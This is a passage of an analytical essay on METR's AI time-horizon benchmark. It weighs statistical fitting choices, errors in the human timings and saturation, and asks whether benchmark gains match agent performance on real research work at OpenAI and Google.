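METR's test is also close to saturation, the point at which its tasks are too easy to tell the best models apart. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. When a model passes nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks and on the shape of the curve METR fits.

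shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, had already complained that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 were. Because METR publishes the topics, a company could raise its horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that six years of data and similar trends on other tests still supported exponential growth.

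In March 2026, Alexander Barry examined the modelling choices for METR, soon after METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. His results and those of ErnestScribbler give a sense of how far a 50% horizon can move:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the fitting mistake | Up to 20% lower for recent models | METR |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
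| Leave out the public tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most others | METR |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | METR |
| Correct for noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | METR |
| Count people's failed attempts | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| Assume all human times are off by the typical difference between people | A factor of 2.3 higher or lower | ErnestScribbler |

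The choice of curve can make a model's measured horizon fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks, and when Barry changed those failures to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there make the fitted slope gentler. A gentler slope also implies more success on very long tasks, where there are few results to constrain the fit. Removing the failures made the curve steeper and lowered the 50% point.

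Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these modelling decisions. It often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and METR's published confidence intervals already account for it.

These corrections affect the first forecast. Using only the private tasks and adjusting for noise puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 5 hours 20 minutes, so on that analysis models had not reached eight hours in February 2026. But at one doubling every 3.6 months, they would have reached it about two months later, still before the middle of the year.

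Horizons at 80% success are even less certain. Moss argued that METR's figures were about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. For what seems to be Opus 4.5, Moss estimated about 5 minutes, while METR estimated 42. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got results about twice as high as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. With estimates this far apart, a claim that a model is 80% reliable at some exact length of task deserves little weight.

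### Why the growth rate is firmer

Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, as Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025. If METR overestimates every horizon by a factor *k*, then log(*kH*) = log *k* + log *H*, so the whole line moves up and its slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler's results fit this pattern, since his changes moved the horizons far more than the doubling time. A constant error does change the date when models reach a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, which take more than eight months on the long-run trend and about four months at the recent pace.

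In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa said he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and he saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. He still trusted the long-run doubling time of six to seven months, because METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. For the same reason, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

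An error that grows with task length distorts the trend, and it distorts a short trend more than a long one. If METR measured the oldest horizons correctly but overestimated the newest by a factor of two, the data would include one false doubling. That would throw off the measured pace by about a tenth over the ten doublings between 2019 and early 2025, but by more than a quarter over a single recent year with three or four doublings.

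There are reasons to suspect such an error. Kwa says a colleague, Tom Cunningham, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human completion times, so METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. According to the statistician who replied to Moss, people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, though he could not test this without more data from METR. If they did, METR would underestimate how long those tasks are, and the true doubling time could be different. I therefore trust the long-run growth rate more than the faster recent one, and either of them more than the horizon of any single model.

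## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Schrittwieser's post moves quickly from test scores to the economy. Someone could accept that models passed eight hours on schedule and still doubt that this is strong evidence about jobs. METR's and GDPval's tasks are self-contained, whereas paid work often has no clear right answer, depends on unwritten context, and involves other people. If companies also train models on tasks that are easy to score, test results could keep rising exponentially while usefulness at work rises much more slowly.

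### Why test scores may flatter AI

The newsletter Understanding AI wrote in April 2026 that METR's benchmark, like most AI benchmarks, uses tasks that are "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified". If a computer can quickly and automatically check whether a task was done successfully, the task can also be used for reinforcement learning. In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR points out that a test avoids overestimating real-world performance only if its tasks are more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

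Adam Scholl (2025), in *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, thinks training is not the only source of bias in benchmarks that are checked automatically. Writing an automatic check requires knowing what a solution looks like, and for many important problems nobody does. Scholl expects problems with known criteria to be easier on average, though he allows for exceptions such as famous open questions in mathematics.

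He also doubts that task length is one coherent scale of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico, factoring an enormous number and persuading a head of state to end a war are difficult in different ways. Scholl compares forecasting transformative AI from METR's tasks to using Stone Age canoeing records to predict the first moon landing.

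One commenter replied that METR's trend is an observed regularity and doesn't need a theory of difficulty. Scholl accepts that a measure can predict well without being coherent, but he thinks the evidence that this one does is weak. The evidence seems stronger than that within METR's mostly software tasks, where Nguyen and Fithian found a fairly steady relationship. On other tasks, apparently sensible measures of difficulty have failed. METR found no significant relationship between the price of a freelance programming job and the success of OpenAI's o1 model, and it found that models answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones. Scholl's doubt is therefore best supported for work that is nothing like METR's tasks.

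Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, raise a related problem in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a steady line on a graph often continues for another year or two, but argue that nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to which real ability. Researchers could predict a language model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, but not how well it would play chess. An important ability could therefore arrive earlier or later than people expect. METR's measurements give no reason to think that companies can hand over a job once AI reaches the eight-hour mark in Schrittwieser's forecast, though the length of a working day sounds like a natural threshold.

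### How the tests differ from a job

Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer, argues that METR's flaws are too serious to repair. Some of his evidence comes from METR itself. None of its original tasks involved working or competing with other agents, few penalized a single mistake, and the environment usually stayed the same unless the AI changed it. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. The low success rate is a good reason to distrust the early time horizons as descriptions of real work, although METR also found that models improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

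His criticism of the human timings is more damaging. He estimates that METR had about three successful attempts per task in its largest set, mostly by people its staff knew. METR paid them by the hour, and only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. When METR tested people on real problems from its own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders. A task that METR counts as five hours might take an experienced employee one hour.

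The usual defence is that a constant error doesn't affect the growth rate. Witkin replies that the error is probably larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time. If experts were no faster than METR's workers on one-minute tasks but ten times faster on ten-hour tasks, with the advantage growing steadily in between, a doubling time of seven months would become about eleven when measured in expert time. Growth would still be exponential, but the forecasts would be much too early. Witkin gives no figures for how the advantage changes with task length. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times hardly change, but that doesn't resolve the question because he used the same workers' timings.

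GDPval avoids some of these problems because its tasks come from experienced professionals and cover far more occupations. But each task is a single exchange, in which the model receives a full request and delivers a product without any feedback from the client. A lawyer would normally revise a brief after the client's comments, and an analyst who found something odd in the data would ask a colleague about it. OpenAI's own researchers found that GPT-5 did worse when they removed context from the requests, so that the model had to infer what the client wanted.

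GPT-5.2's score of 70.9% therefore measures the quality of the finished work when someone else has defined the job. Such work can be worth a lot of money, but someone still has to write the request and spend time checking the result.

### What happens inside OpenAI

AI companies have begun to publish data on how their own employees use agents, which is closer to the evidence the critics want. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

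These rates are far lower than METR's results suggest. A model with GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours and a success curve as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would have about a 93% chance of completing a three-hour task.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could, with a human directing the work, carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning was a minimal part of what agents produced. Researchers still found agents useful enough that, by mid-August, they were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, which suggests that AI can change how people work well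 before it can replace them for a day.

OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and the company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so they may avoid those they expect an agent to fail.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses these data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong. Naam compares the length of task that models should manage at 80% success with the length they manage inside OpenAI and Google. Google's figures come from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

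He starts with a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and converts it into the time horizon that METR would be expected to measure. Since a steady rise in ECI goes with exponential growth in horizons, such a conversion has the form

log h = a + b · ECI

where *a* and *b* come from models with both kinds of score. He then divides the projected horizon by the company's internal one:

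| Projection at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From ECI, for the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| From ECI, for the best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |
| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The projection for the best model is 26.7 hours. Dividing this by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 are based on the same internal horizons, the expected METR measurements for the companies' own models are between six and seven hours.

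Naam lists three objections to his own analysis, starting with the choice of ECI. The conversion from ECI score to time horizon is exponential, so a modest error in the score or in *b* can multiply the projected horizon. METR's direct measurements suggest a lower figure. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes in February, and at one doubling every 3.6 months the best model would have reached about four and a half hours by September. That is about a sixth of Naam's 26.7 hours and would reduce the ratio from 133 to about 22.

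Horizons at 80% success are also hard to estimate. If Moss was right that METR's estimates are about ten times too high, much of the gap comes from METR's statistics and would exist even if real work were no harder than the test.

Another objection is that some of the tasks researchers hand over may be impossible, because the idea doesn't work or the request makes no sense. Such tasks can sharply lower a horizon measured at 80% success. If one task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%, and its horizon would be close to zero. OpenAI's two known points, 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours, allow a rough estimate of the effect. If success on feasible tasks falls with length as steeply as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's tests, the points fit when about 15% of tasks are impossible. The 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would then be about 50 minutes,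 and Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to about 8. How much of this correction is fair depends on how often human researchers fail at the same tasks.

If Anthropic is far ahead, that could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with results at OpenAI or Google. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's projection with its own results. Anthropic could help settle whether its agents do better by publishing more of what it redacted from METR's assessment.

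Naam's ratios therefore look too high, but a substantial gap remains. Without any correction for impossible tasks, a success curve through OpenAI's two points crosses 50%, the success rate METR normally uses, at a little over two hours. GPT-6 Astra's figure on METR's tests is about 40 hours, nearly twenty times as long. METR times people who are new to a project, and has found that insiders are 5 to 18 times faster. If OpenAI's task lengths assume researchers who know the code, that could explain most of the difference. The agents would then be no worse at real work than on tests, but a task that METR counts as an hour long would be much easier than one that takes an employee an hour.

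### Tasks that need judgement

Even OpenAI's data mostly concern tasks that a researcher has already chosen. Kinniment and colleagues included more open-ended tasks in METR's November update to see how models do when they have to judge what is worthwhile. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them.

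In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can be competent without being worth using, but they give different impressions of how close the models are. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also included rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks it used to test Opus 5.5 in September.

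Models have improved at designing evaluations, but knowing that they now pass a threshold they once failed isn't enough to calculate a growth rate. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Schrittwieser's method requires a measured trend, which does not yet exist for this kind of work.

METR's pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows a similar split. METR (2026) considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR drafted that summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it.

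### A constant lag or a widening gap

A large gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work doesn't by itself refute an extrapolation. If models are always 20 times worse at real tasks than on METR's tests, the predicted abilities would only arrive later, by about 16 months at one doubling every 3.6 months.

In METR's July 2025 comparison across domains, time horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Part of that gap may have been a narrow problem with tools, since one test's creators attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

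The same comparison also contains the best evidence against a constant lag. Tesla's self-driving system had a doubling time of about 20 months, much longer than any other METR examined, and it was the only case measured by real-world performance instead of a benchmark. Driving is very different from office work, so one slow case doesn't prove much. METR said it didn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was a constant factor or a difference in growth rates.

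OpenAI's data now give a rough answer for research. Between March and October, success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, so the odds of success rose from about 0.30 to 0.85. With METR's formula, the horizon grows by a factor of

(0.85 / 0.30)^(1/β)

If β is 1, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew by a factor of about 2.8 in seven months, doubling every four and a half months. If success falls more gently with length, as OpenAI's two October points suggest, β is about 0.6 and the horizon doubled in under three months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the two. The horizon of just over two hours in October 2026 is about what METR first measured for GPT-5 in August 2025, so at 50% success, real research tasks seem to lag by a bit over a year, with no clear sign that the lag is growing.

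Naam disagrees, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Four months is only about one doubling at METR's pace, and OpenAI says that researchers were delegating increasingly complex tasks, which could hold down the success rate even among tasks of similar length. Still, he may be right about reliability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, while Opus 4.6's was about a tenth, so the 80% horizon had fallen further behind even on METR's own tests. OpenAI's 80% horizon of 12 minutes is slightly below the 15 minutes that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out some 20 months earlier.

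If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks keeps doubling every three and a half to four and a half months, agents there will complete half of their eight-hour tasks without help by about mid-2027. Schrittwieser's first prediction, read as a forecast about research work at one AI company, would then come true about a year late.
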